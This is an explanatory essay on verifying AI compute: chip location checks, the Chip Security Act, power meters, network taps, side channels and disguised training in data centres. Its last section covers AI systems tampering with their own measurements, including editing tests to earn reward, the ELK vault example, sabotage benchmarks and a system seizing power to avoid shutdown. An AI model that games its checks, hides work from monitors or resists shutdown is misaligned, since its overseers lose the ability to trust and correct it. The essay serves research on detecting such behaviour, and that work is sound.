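*5G CATS* (2026) notes that Nvidia's separate attestation service certifies a chip's firmware and security mode but not its location. The paper proposes building enforcement into the hardware, whereas timing methods only report a suspicious location and leave the response to an exporter or regulator.

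### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in May 2025, would direct the Commerce Department to require location verification for advanced AI chips that leave the country. PolicyRisk's *Chip Security Act* gives a deadline of 180 days after enactment, followed within a year by a study of further measures such as tamper prevention. The bill does not prescribe signal timing. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), the draft would also accept facility inspections or company statements, both of which a dishonest owner can fake more easily than signal timing.

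The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill unanimously in March 2026. By 9 December it was part of the House's final version of the annual defence bill, and Congress was expected to vote within days, according to The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026).

Supporters stress how little anyone knows about where chips go after export. Dorsey (2026), in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, calls timing one of the most promising solutions. It is also cheap, with Avellar and Grunewald estimating under $1 million for the firmware and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the landmark servers.

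The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsored the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could meet the requirements. They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests to confirm his account. Even so, the prototype and Nvidia's own product make the claim of infeasibility hard to defend.

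The security objection deserves more weight. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* warns that a location feature could give attackers a new way into the chips. The CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* replies that the bill rules out requiring a kill switch or a function that limits where the chip works. That addresses deliberate sabotage but not ordinary software bugs. A small program that only signs random numbers would be much less risky than one that also collects detailed data about the server.

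Resellers physically smuggle AI chips, and location checks make this harder. The checks don't detect remote rental, because a chip can stay where its licence says while a customer in China uses it over the internet. Hoefer argues in *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* that Congress is chasing an illusion, and he has a point about rental. Finding out what a chip computes takes other measurements. IAPS expects location checks to deter companies that fear being caught, but probably not a state that doesn't. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, similarly argues that governance hardware should aim to reveal tampering, because preventing it entirely is unrealistic.

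The check will work only if someone follows up on missing replies, because a smuggler can keep a chip offline or block its messages. If 1 percent of honestly used chips were switched off or under repair at any one time, about 1,000 chips in a fleet of 100,000 would fail to reply for legitimate reasons, and 50 smuggled ones would be hard to pick out. Repeated checks would help, since most chips under repair would eventually start replying again. Signal timing also cannot track chips that are still in a warehouse or on a ship.

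Avellar and Grunewald suggest a physical check that could cover the silent chips. The US government would ask an owner to send randomly chosen chips to a nearby embassy or trade office within 24 to 48 hours. If an owner had smuggled out a tenth of their chips, a request for 20 would include at least one missing chip 88 percent of the time. The owner could not satisfy the request with a copied key and a cheap computer, but staff would still have to recognise a replica or a swapped serial number.

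## AI data centres: checking declared computing with meters and network taps

Signal timing can show that a chip is in Malaysia, but not what it is computing. Suppose rival states agree to train large AI models only after certain safety tests. The operator, the company or state that runs a data centre, then declares what its chips did. But the operator also controls the chips, their software and their logs, so a dishonest operator could forge these records like any ordinary sensor reading.

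In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) say an outside verifier would have to establish that declared work happened as described and followed the rules, and that no large undeclared work took place in known or hidden data centres. They propose six layers of evidence. Three depend on people: whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and intelligence agencies. The other three are technical: security features in the chips, network taps, and analog sensors such as power meters.

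### What each technical layer trusts

AI chips could keep signed records of their own work. A feature called secure boot lets only approved system software start, and that software could sign a certificate stating which code and data produced a given model. This gives the most detailed view because the software has direct access to both. But the verifier has to trust the chip's designers, its manufacturer and the protection of its keys, which the operator can try to extract. Baker and colleagues doubt that current AI chips have robust security features, and hardware flaws usually cannot be fixed after manufacture. They calculate that replacing four million chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

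A network tap is a separate device that copies the data passing through a cable. The verifier has to trust the tap and be sure that no data bypass it. Taps between chips would reveal the most, but those links carry terabytes per second and are often proprietary. Links between servers are easier to tap, but at 100 gigabytes per second the data would still fill a one-terabyte disk in ten seconds, so the tap has to keep random samples or process the data immediately. The operator may also encrypt the traffic. Baker and colleagues add that nobody has yet worked out how to prove from such samples that the chips ran only the declared program.

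Analog sensors measure power, heat or electromagnetic emissions from outside the chip. They provide independent evidence because changing the chip's software does not alter the meter's own electronics. The verifier has to trust the meter and its seals, and check that no hidden cable or generator bypasses the meter. The main weakness is that a power reading gives little information about which program ran. Baker and colleagues therefore combine sensors with re-execution, in which the verifier reruns randomly chosen parts of the declared work on trusted computers and compares the results.

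### Accounting for chip-hours

Even without knowing what a chip computed, a verifier can check whether the declared work is enough to explain how long the chips were running. Baker and colleagues call this compute accounting. In its simplest form,

chip-hours accounted for = declared operations ÷ (peak operations per chip-hour × utilization).

An operation is a single addition or multiplication. Utilization is the fraction of the chip's peak speed that the work achieves. It is well below 1 because chips wait for data much of the time.

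For example, 10,000 chips running for 30 days provide 7.2 million chip-hours. Suppose each chip has a peak of 3.6 × 10^18 operations per hour, the verifier assumes 50 percent utilization, and the operator declares 1.08 × 10^25 operations. The declared work then accounts for

1.08 × 10^25 ÷ (3.6 × 10^18 × 0.5) = 6 million chip-hours.

That leaves 1.2 million chip-hours, or a sixth of the total, which is room for about 2.2 × 10^24 hidden operations. The gap could also be innocent, because the chips may have waited for repairs or run less efficiently than the verifier assumed. The answer depends heavily on that assumption:

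| Assumed utilization | Chip-hours accounted for | Chip-hours left over | Room for hidden operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 percent | 7.5 million | none | none |
| 45 percent | 6.7 million | 0.5 million | 0.9 × 10^24 |
| 50 percent | 6.0 million | 1.2 million | 2.2 × 10^24 |
| 55 percent | 5.5 million | 1.7 million | 3.5 × 10^24 |
| 60 percent | 5.0 million | 2.2 million | 4.8 × 10^24 |

At 40 percent utilization, the declared work would have needed more chip-hours than were available, so either utilization was higher or the declaration is false. Raising the assumed utilization from 50 to 60 percent more than doubles the room for hidden work. According to Baker and colleagues, real utilization ranges from below 1 percent to around 90 percent, depending on the workload, hardware and software, although large training runs commonly achieve about 50 percent.

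A verifier who underestimates chip utilisation can miss hidden work completely. Suppose the verifier assumes 50 percent utilisation and the operator declares 1.3 × 10^25 operations, which at that rate accounts for all 7.2 million chip-hours. If the operator's engineers actually achieve 60 percent, the declared work takes only 6 million chip-hours. The operator can use the other 1.2 million for hidden work, and the declaration will still match the verifier's calculation.

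Baker and colleagues therefore advise estimating utilization on the high side, but an honest operator may then be unable to account for all its chip-hours. If the verifier assumes 60 percent utilization and the operator ran the chips at 42 percent all month, 30 percent of the chip-hours are unexplained. The verifier could help the operator reach 60 percent, perhaps for a fee, since the operator would save on electricity. That might work between allies, but rivals would probably object to sharing their engineering methods.

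An operator can also inflate the declaration by reporting the same job twice or by including pointless calculations that it never ran. Re-execution has to catch both, and Baker and colleagues consider the pointless calculations the hardest case.

### Why power does not reveal the number of operations

Every operation uses energy, so a sealed power meter might seem to avoid guessing at utilization. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, tested how far this works. They write the power draw as

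P = rF + P₀,

where F is the number of operations per second, r is the energy per operation and P₀ is the power used for everything else, such as cooling. The meter measures only P, while the operator controls the other three.

On an Nvidia A100, an AI chip introduced in 2020, r ranged from 0.79 to 19.5 picojoules. Most of the difference came from the number format, since multiplying 8-bit integers takes far less energy than multiplying 32-bit numbers. The values being multiplied also changed r by a factor of almost two, because multiplying zeros switches fewer transistors.

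Even if the verifier can confirm that the declared work used 16-bit numbers, the energy per operation can still range from 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules, so a truthfully declared job of 10^18 operations could use between 1.10 and 2.19 megajoules. If the job used the lower amount, the remaining 1.09 megajoules could power about 2 × 10^18 hidden operations of the kind that uses the least energy, twice the declared number.

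Hidden work also needs free time on the chip. Given both limits, Kimpson and colleagues calculated that a power meter could fail to rule out hidden work equal to 1.16 times the chip's peak capacity in the declared format. The figure can exceed 1 because the chip performs 8-bit operations twice as fast as 16-bit ones. This worst case arises when the declared work fills about 42 percent of peak capacity, as it does in the 10,000-chip example. The calculation combines extremes that may never occur together, but in real runs with matched energy use, the researchers hid work equal to 0.41 of capacity.

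If the verifier re-executes the declared work to measure its energy use and also knows the chip's clock speed, the bound falls to 0.34. No deployable method can yet establish the clock speed, and without it the bound stays near 1. If the hidden work must also resemble the real AI calculations that the researchers measured, the bound falls to 0.071, and a tighter estimate of P₀ lowers it to 0.059. These last two figures depend on an assumption about what the operator wants to hide, which is risky when the operator is the adversary. The measurements also came from the chip's own energy counter in a cooperative laboratory, and an external meter would add its own errors.

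### Recognising training by its power draw

The pattern of power use over time can at least show what kind of work a chip is doing. Training repeats a cycle in which the chip processes data, calculates corrections and updates the model. Inference, the use of a finished model, has no update step.

Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current probe around the supply cables of an Nvidia H200 and made 930 five-second recordings. Their software distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy, even for models that were not in its training data. They also tried four ways of disguising training as inference, which slowed the training by 28 to 69 percent. They tested the software on each disguise after training it on the others. It detected three of them at least 99 percent of the time, but the hardest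 only 48 to 88 percent of the time. Adding a rule to detect training's update step raised that rate to at least 98 percent.

The chips' built-in counters are cheaper to use. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) read nine of them once a second on nine types of GPU. They identified training with 98.2 percent accuracy overall, but 43 to 87 percent in the hardest disguised cases. Whether the counters can be trusted depends on who is hiding the training. A cloud company can rely on them to check a customer who controls only their own programs. An operator who controls the whole machine could replace the readings, so Rahman and Tajdari say this case requires protected hardware that does not yet exist in a reliable form.

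Both methods learn from examples of training, including disguised training. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) instead used recordings of permitted work only and flagged anything that differed from them. On one H200 running a small model, the method caught all 188 hidden training episodes, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. One alarm is too few to establish a rate, but if that frequency held, 10,000 chips would produce about 1,100 false alarms an hour.

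This method relies on genuine recordings of permitted work to set its alarm threshold. When training made up about 5 percent of those recordings, the monitor completely missed one type of hidden training. It still detected ordinary training and raised no unusual alarms, so a simple test would not have exposed the fault. The verifier therefore has to guard the recording session as carefully as the probe.

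A meter for the whole building would be much easier to install. In a large training run, thousands of chips alternate between calculating and exchanging results about once a second, so the building's power draw rises and falls. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, simulated this pattern and detected at least 96 percent of undisguised runs from five minutes of data, with a false-alarm rate of 1 percent. Continuous monitoring at that rate would produce about three false alarms a day per building. The most effective of eight disguises hid training in up to 73 percent of the five-minute periods, but a full day of observation still caught at least 87 percent of the disguised runs. In small experiments, this disguise required 93 to 267 percent more computing to train an equally good model. The results still need testing at a real facility, where other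 machinery with a similar rhythm could set off the detector.

Traffic patterns look less promising. Scher and Thiergart note that training and inference can both involve heavy communication within a server, so the volume of traffic may not distinguish them. The number of chips working together would be a better indicator, but a state could split one large job into many smaller ones that look harmless.

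Even perfect recognition of training would not verify compliance with every rule. An agreement might allow only approved models, or forbid using them for certain purposes. A power trace that correctly indicates inference does not show which model was running or what someone asked it to do.

### Hashing the traffic

Network taps can collect more detailed evidence without giving the verifier the data. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes putting taps on every link between a data centre and the outside world. The taps hash all the traffic and send the hashes to the verifier, while the operator keeps the original data. Later, the verifier picks some hashes at random and asks for the matching data. The operator cannot substitute other data, because its hash would not match. An isolated computer then reruns the work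 that supposedly produced the data and checks the result.

If a fraction p of the records is false, checking k random ones will find at least one false record with probability

1 − (1 − p)^k.

If one record in 1,000 is false, 3,200 checks give a 96 percent chance of detection, however much traffic there is. Rarer violations take many more checks, about three million for a 95 percent chance if one record in a million is false.

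Network traffic can also carry hidden messages in packet timing or in fields that normally contain random numbers, much like the subliminal channels in signatures. The proposed device therefore changes the timing and fills those fields with random numbers that the two sides generate jointly. The taps are meant to keep the results of hidden computing from leaving through the tapped cables, but Cankaya and colleagues acknowledge that the taps do not stop the computing itself.

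### Trusted chips or inspectable glass

The operator fears that the verifier could use the tap to steal a valuable model, and the verifier fears that the operator could make the tap report false hashes.

One option is to build devices that both sides can trust. Baker and colleagues suggest simple, open designs and the same kind of joint review and random dismantling as for warhead detectors, with both sides also watching the manufacturing. If this worked, both sides could accept the results from a single device. Security features inside the AI chips would give the most precise evidence, if both sides trusted them.

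In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a 2026 working draft from the non-profit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Cankaya argues that researchers should put much less effort into this. The paper cites demonstrations of sabotage that changes only the chemical treatment of a chip's silicon. Because the chip's layout stays intact, the sabotage is nearly impossible to detect, even with an electron microscope. Nuclear arms-control researchers have spent three decades trying to build electronics that rivals can both trust, but according to Cankaya they have succeeded only with extremely simple chips.

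The low-trust design uses separate computers for each side and connects them with optical parts that both can inspect:

1. The verifier's tap hashes the traffic and sends the hashes out through an optical fibre. A splitter, made by fusing glass fibres together, gives the operator a copy of this signal.
2. The operator calculates the same hashes from its own record of the traffic, to confirm that the tap is sending nothing else.
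3. The operator's equipment receives the signal and transmits it again with new timing, which removes any message hidden in the light itself. Another splitter returns a copy to the verifier's tap, which checks that the hashes are unchanged.
4. For an audit, the operator puts the requested data into an isolated room inside the data centre. Each side's computer re-executes the work there, and a result leaves the room only if both computers agree.

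Each side has to trust its own computers and the glass splitter, but not the other side's chips. The splitter is far easier to inspect than a processor because it has no logic that could hide a secret function.

With only two computers, a disagreement does not show which one is wrong, so either side could block an unwelcome result. A deliberate disagreement also leaks one bit of information, so Cankaya proposes an agreed limit on how often disagreements may happen. A third computer from a neutral state would allow a majority vote, if at most one of the three was dishonest.

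Re-execution is also difficult, because chips can round numbers differently and produce slightly different answers from the same program. Cankaya cites a system that gets identical results on several Nvidia GPUs by fixing the order of the calculations. Rivals might have to do this across chips from different manufacturers.

For an agreement in the next few years, the low-trust design seems the better choice, mainly because it works with existing AI chips. Jointly trusted chips would take years to design, and a flaw discovered later could require replacing them all. Baker and colleagues also favour separate monitoring devices while the chips remain insecure, so the two positions differ mostly on whether two rivals can ever trust a complicated device.

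### Guards, false alarms and unknown sites

The taps are useless if data can get around them. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026) considers how data could bypass them through radio, sound, power cables, cooling water and people carrying storage devices. It proposes metal enclosures, filters, jammers and sensors, along with guards and unannounced inspections. The equipment would cost an estimated 1 percent or less of the price of the computers it protects. This estimate is based on a three-week study of the literature and covers only parts, not guards' wages.

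The proposal is affordable because it tolerates a leak of a few thousand bits per second. At 5,000 bits per second, copying a model with 70 billion parameters would take more than three years. But MIRI cites a laboratory experiment that used sound to send 17 million bits per second through six centimetres of steel. At that rate, copying the same model would take about nine hours.

Limiting leaks to 5,000 bits per second offers less protection if the operator wants to hide a model's answers instead of the model itself, because a thousand words of plain text can leak in about ten seconds. Cankaya considers the forbidden use of an approved model the hardest violation to detect, and this limit alone would not prevent it.

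False alarms could also undermine an agreement. A hash may fail to match because the operator cheated, because cosmic radiation flipped a bit in memory, or because the checking software has a bug. If an operator can always blame a malfunction, the threat of detection won't deter cheating, but if the verifier treats every malfunction as cheating, the agreement will collapse. Cankaya expects a system to check millions of pieces of work a day, so even one error per million honest checks would cause several false alarms daily. The draft recommends measuring normal error rates before deployment and agreeing on how much the operator must disclose as an investigation proceeds, but it doesn't specify the details of that procedure.

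Taps and meters do not cover a data centre that the verifier does not know about. Baker and colleagues suggest tracking chips from manufacture to destruction, and supporting this with inspections, satellite images, suppliers' records and whistleblowers. Location checks could help with exported chips, but a state that manufactures its own could leave some out of the register. The total of 7.2 million chip-hours in the accounting example is reliable only if there really are 10,000 chips.

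### Pilots and official interest

Most of this technology is still at the laboratory or design stage. The two current-probe studies used an H200 hosted by Amodo Design, which offers instrumented chips for security research. Baker and colleagues mention an open-source program that produces a limited version of signed workload certificates. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a small team of engineers would need a few months to develop a demonstration tap. In 2025, Baker and colleagues called for pilots with AI companies and government AI institutes, but the 2026 studies report only laboratory measurements, simulations and designs, and none tested a complete system in a working data centre.

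Governments have shown more interest in reporting than in independent measurement. From October 2023 to January 2025, a US executive order required companies to report training runs of more than 10^26 operations, as Rahman and Tajdari recount. The computing that could be hidden in the 10,000-chip example is only about 2 percent of that threshold, but a site ten times as large with the same unexplained share could hide that much in less than five months. Cankaya and colleagues quote US Vice President JD Vance, who was asked about pausing dangerous AI development and said he did not know, partly because China might not pause. Verification could address that concern, but his answer did not commit the United States to developing it.

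## AI systems that can alter the measurements used to judge them

The forger can also be an AI system, if developers train or judge it by measurements that its own actions can change. For example, a developer might reward a coding model whenever its program passes a set of tests. The model can earn the reward by writing a correct program or by altering the tests so that they always pass. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) uses the term measurement tampering for cases where a system manipulates several measurements to make a bad result look good. Training reinforces whatever behaviour scores well, so a system can learn to tamper without having a hostile purpose.

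### The guarded vault

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates the problem with a thought experiment about an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. A prediction model forecasts what the cameras will show after any sequence of actions, and a planning program searches for a sequence whose forecast footage looks good to people. The footage would show a diamond whether the system locked out a thief or let the thief take the diamond and placed a screen with its picture in front of the camera. Because the planner compares only the forecast footage, it would not favor the plan that protects the diamond.

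The prediction model has to take the screen into account, or it would predict footage of an empty vault. Its internal calculations therefore contain, somewhere, the information that the diamond is gone, although no camera shows this. Christiano and colleagues call this information latent knowledge and ask how to train a model to report it.

### More sensors make deception harder

An obvious response is to add sensors. Alignment Research Center's *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals*, a follow-up from the organisation that published the vault example, explains why this may not be enough. (ELK stands for eliciting latent knowledge.)

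Designers might hide extra microphones and show their readings only to the people who grade the model's answers. The model may still infer that the microphones exist, perhaps from the designers' past habits. It can then work out what all the sensors would show and give the answer that people would believe. *Some hacky ELK ideas* suggests that hidden sensors help most when faking their readings takes separate work, and the same is true of an independent modality.

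Another proposal is to ask the model what an imaginary sensor would have shown. The model has learned only from real sensors, so its answer about an imaginary one may be meaningless. If the system would have tampered with that sensor too, the accurate answer is a tampered reading.

People could also ask a second AI system for an experiment that exposes tampering, but the experiment might itself tamper with the sensors and make an honest vault look suspicious. Trusting only short experiments would help if exposing old tampering were always quicker than faking new evidence, but it may not be. In an example from the Alignment Research Center, tampering that takes 10N + 100 steps takes N steps to expose, so the quickest new tampering takes 100 steps. Tampering that took 200 steps can be exposed in 10, but tampering that took 2,100 steps takes 200 to expose, twice as long as the quickest new tampering.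 A vault with that much tampering would then look safer than an honest one.

The Alignment Research Center claims that such failures are possible but does not estimate how likely they are. Each additional sensor can still make deception harder. But one system may be able to influence every sensor in the vault, in which case the majority limit applies no matter how many sensors there are.

A cryptographic device would have a similar gap. A chip attached to the diamond could sign a fresh random number, which a picture of the diamond could not do. The signature would prove that the chip was still in the vault, but a thief could leave the chip behind and take the diamond.

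### Rewarding correct answers

Developers could instead ask the model whether the diamond is safe and reward correct answers. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* that this cannot guarantee honesty. They compare an honest model, which reports its own best guess, with an "evaluation simulator", which reports what the evaluator will believe. If the evaluator is right about every training question, both models can give the same answers and earn the same reward. Their answers differ only after training, on questions the evaluator gets wrong.

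If the evaluator makes mistakes during training that a model can learn to predict, the evaluation simulator scores higher than the honest model. Friedl and colleagues give the example of a weather model whose wind gauge has jammed and always shows "no wind". If the developers check its answers against another station, the model does best by estimating the wind from its other readings. If they check against the jammed gauge, it does best by repeating "no wind". The second station helps with questions about wind, but not with questions about sunshine if neither station measures it.

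The theorem covers training that depends only on behaviour and does not favour any one model over others that perform equally well. It does not show that dishonest models are likely. It also does not rule out training that uses information about a model's internal workings, which Friedl and colleagues suggest exploring.

### Four datasets from 2023

Roger and colleagues at the non-profit Redwood Research built the first benchmarks for detecting measurement tampering. Each has a trusted set, with cases simple enough to rule out tampering, and an untrusted set, where tampering may have happened. The detector learns from each case's text, its measurements and its set. Only the researchers know the true outcomes in the untrusted set.

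| Dataset | What the detector should find out | Measurements | Trusted set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vault | Whether a diamond is still in a simulated vault after a short program has run | Shine, hardness and a printed list of contents | Programs built only from simple actions |
| Stories | Whether an AI in a story really reaches its profit target | GPT-4's predictions of what an auditor would find in three checks | Stories in very simple English |
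| Text properties | Whether a text meets a certain condition | Three features that an edited version should have if it does | Conditions and edits that cannot mislead |
| Functions | Whether a program is correct | Results of several tests | Programs of at most four lines |

The hard part is distinguishing real positives, where all measurements are good because the outcome is good, from fake positives, where all measurements are good despite a bad outcome. In the vault dataset, 40 percent of the untrusted training cases were real positives and 10 percent were fake positives.

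The most successful method uses examples of failed tampering. If a system replaces the footage from one vault camera but not the other, the two will disagree. Roger and colleagues trained a language model to predict the measurements. They then trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal values, to distinguish trusted cases from untrusted ones with conflicting measurements. They hoped that the internal signs of failed tampering would also appear when tampering succeeded.

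Their other methods included a probe meant to detect cases unlike the trusted ones, on the assumption that fake positives would differ from those cases more than real positives would. Another method, exclusion fine-tuning, excluded untrusted cases with all-good measurements from part of the training so that the model would not learn to treat tampering as success.

### What the scores mean

The benchmark score is the chance that a detector ranks a random real positive above a random fake one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1. *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement* (Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues, 2025) reports that in 2023 the probe for failed tampering scored 0.95 on the vault and 0.86 on the stories. Exclusion fine-tuning scored 0.89 on the vault but performed poorly on the stories. On text properties, the probe beat simple methods but scored well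 below a probe trained on the true answers. On functions, no new method beat the simple ones.

A score of 0.95 sounds better than it is. Suppose that 1,000 cases have good measurements and 200 of them are fake, the same ratio as in the vault's training data. If the detector's scores for real and fake cases follow bell curves of equal width, catching 190 of the fakes has this cost:

| Benchmark score | Genuine successes wrongly flagged, out of 800 |
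|---|---|
| 0.86 | about 440 |
| 0.95 | about 200 |
| 0.985 | about 60 |

Roger and colleagues acknowledge that they wrote the tampering into fixed datasets and never trained a system to avoid the detector. They also acknowledge that two of the datasets lack strong traces of failed tampering, which the best method relies on.

In one variant of the stories, the text stated whether the auditor would find evidence of tampering, and the probe stopped working. The researchers think such a probe may learn whether the auditor would notice tampering instead of whether any occurred. It would then miss the cases where the tampering succeeded. Training the whole model instead of only a probe raised the score to between 0.90 and 0.95 in some versions.

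### Detection since 2023

Daniels and colleagues repeated the 2023 method and got higher scores, 0.985 on the vault and 0.961 on the stories. They suspect chance differences in training explain the increase and warn against comparing the two sets of results, so the higher scores are weak evidence of progress. The models had about 350 million and 1 billion parameters, which is very small by 2026 standards.

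Their own method, ACE, does not need measurements from the untrusted set. It trains two classifiers to agree on the trusted cases but confidently disagree on some untrusted ones. Ideally, one learns to predict whether the diamond is present and the other learns to predict the measurements. As in list-decodable learning, someone must still choose from the resulting short list of candidates. The choice is easy here because tampering only makes bad outcomes look good. When the two classifiers disagree, the one that reports a missing diamond should be right.

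ACE came within 0.01 of the probe on the vault and clearly beat simple methods on the stories. It could therefore be useful against a system that leaves no failed attempts behind. Its main weakness is that the classifiers may disagree about something irrelevant.

A broader approach, mechanistic anomaly detection, looks for outputs that a model produces through an unusual internal process, without having to explain that process. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, tested it on models with planted odd behaviour. Detectors did well on some tasks, but none worked across all models and tasks. The researchers think the approach may be useful when little is at stake, but is not yet ready for more serious uses.

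The test was also too easy. EleutherAI's *MAD research update* explains that a detector could get a perfect score by checking whether the name "Alice" or "Bob" appeared in the prompt. The group then built a harder version with many different names. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) instead uses influence functions, which estimate how much particular training examples affect an output.

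A 2026 benchmark called ASMR-Bench asks auditors to find sabotage in machine-learning experiments. Intelligibberish's *When AI Sabotages Science, We Catch It Less Than Half the Time* (2026) reports that the auditors scored 0.77 at telling sabotaged work from honest work and fixed 42 percent of the sabotage. Its conclusion that the other 58 percent would pass review does not follow, because an auditor can suspect an experiment without finding the fault. Still, 0.77 is a poor score. On the same bell-curve assumption as before, auditors would have to flag more than 70 percent of the honest experiments to catch 95 percent of the sabotaged ones.

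The best detection scores come from small models on artificial tasks, so they are weak evidence of how well the same methods would work on the strongest models of 2026.

### A meter outside the system's reach

Roger and colleagues give the example of an AI system that runs a power plant. It could appear to succeed by reselling electricity it had bought, or by hacking the electricity meters. A sealed meter on the generator's output would expose the resale, because it would measure the electricity generated rather than the electricity sold.

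That meter is an anchor only if the system cannot alter the meter, its settings or the path its readings take. If the readings pass through a server whose files the system can edit, the meter is no longer an anchor. The meter could sign its readings before they reach the server, so that later edits can be detected. The system also should not direct the people who maintain the meter, because if it issues their work orders, it could have them move the meter.

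A second company's records would make the forgery even harder. A gas-fired plant that delivers 100 megawatts for a day at 50 percent efficiency burns gas containing 4,800 megawatt-hours of energy. If the pipeline company's meter shows that it delivered almost no gas, the plant did not generate the electricity.

These meters cannot detect harm outside the plant. In a discussion under *Benchmarks for measurement tampering detection*, the Redwood researchers' summary of their work, a reader asked about a system that seizes power far beyond the plant to prevent a shutdown. The researchers replied that if this took many actions over a long time, the early ones should have measurable effects close to the plant. They treat a sudden escape as a separate problem. Meters also measure an action's result only afterward, which is too late if one action can cause a disaster.

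### Outcomes that no instrument measures

Protecting a measurement from tampering does not help if it measures the wrong thing. One program in the functions dataset should add two numbers, but it returns twice the first. It passes both of its tests, 1 + 1 and 2 + 2. Running the tests on a protected computer would not reveal the error, because the program really does pass them. A test with two numbers drawn at random from 1 to 100 would expose the error 99 percent of the time. This test works because anyone can calculate the correct sum without relying on the program.

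No such calculation can show whether financial advice was sound. The customer may find out only after 20 years, and even then good advice can have a bad result through bad luck. A satisfaction rating is available immediately, but persuasive bad advice can raise it. A company could store the ratings where the system cannot edit them, but the system would still influence them through its advice, just as a lighter held beside a temperature sensor raises the reading. Independent experts could review a random sample of the advice without seeing the ratings, but their reviews would be limited by how well they understand the subject.

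People disagree about how many important tasks are like this. Roger and colleagues believe that detecting tampering would be enough to oversee quite powerful systems on many tasks, because concrete short-term results would reveal most failures. They concede that it might not work for research whose value people recognise only after a problem is solved. A reviewer of their summary argues that robust, redundant measurements are impossible for most of the important tasks people want AI to do. The reviewer's position seems stronger for advice, research and policy, while that of Roger and colleagues seems stronger for power plants and other physical work.

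### Reading the model instead

Where no independent instrument exists, the main alternative is to look for signs of tampering in the model's internal representations. Supporters point out that a model that accurately predicts tampered readings probably represents the tampering too. Redwood researchers argue in *Measurement tampering detection as a special case of weak-to-strong generalization* that detecting tampering should be easier than training strong models with labels from weaker ones in general.

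*Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (Nguyen et al., 2025) found that simple probes could extract a model's internal representation of whether it was being tested. Probes don't rely on the model's own explanations, which may not match how it reached its answer. But recognizing a test is much simpler than knowing whether a pension plan is sound.

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), a review of research on how neural networks work internally, describes monitoring as a promising use of this research. It also notes that current tools can identify which features are active in a model but not which mechanisms are. Researchers need to identify the active mechanisms to recognise when a model has acted for an unusual reason.

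A probe also needs training examples with trusted answers. If all of these are easy cases, the probe may learn what people would believe instead of what is true, as may have happened in the altered stories. Training a system to avoid a probe's alarms might also teach it to hide the signal the probe detects instead of ceasing to tamper, and the 2023 benchmarks did not test this.

A physical meter has a clear advantage for the outcome it measures, since its accuracy does not depend on how a neural network represents the world. It can also supply trusted readings for training and checking a probe. But a probe that correctly detects false reports of a power plant's output may still fail on financial advice, and that failure is hard to detect without a trusted measure of good advice.
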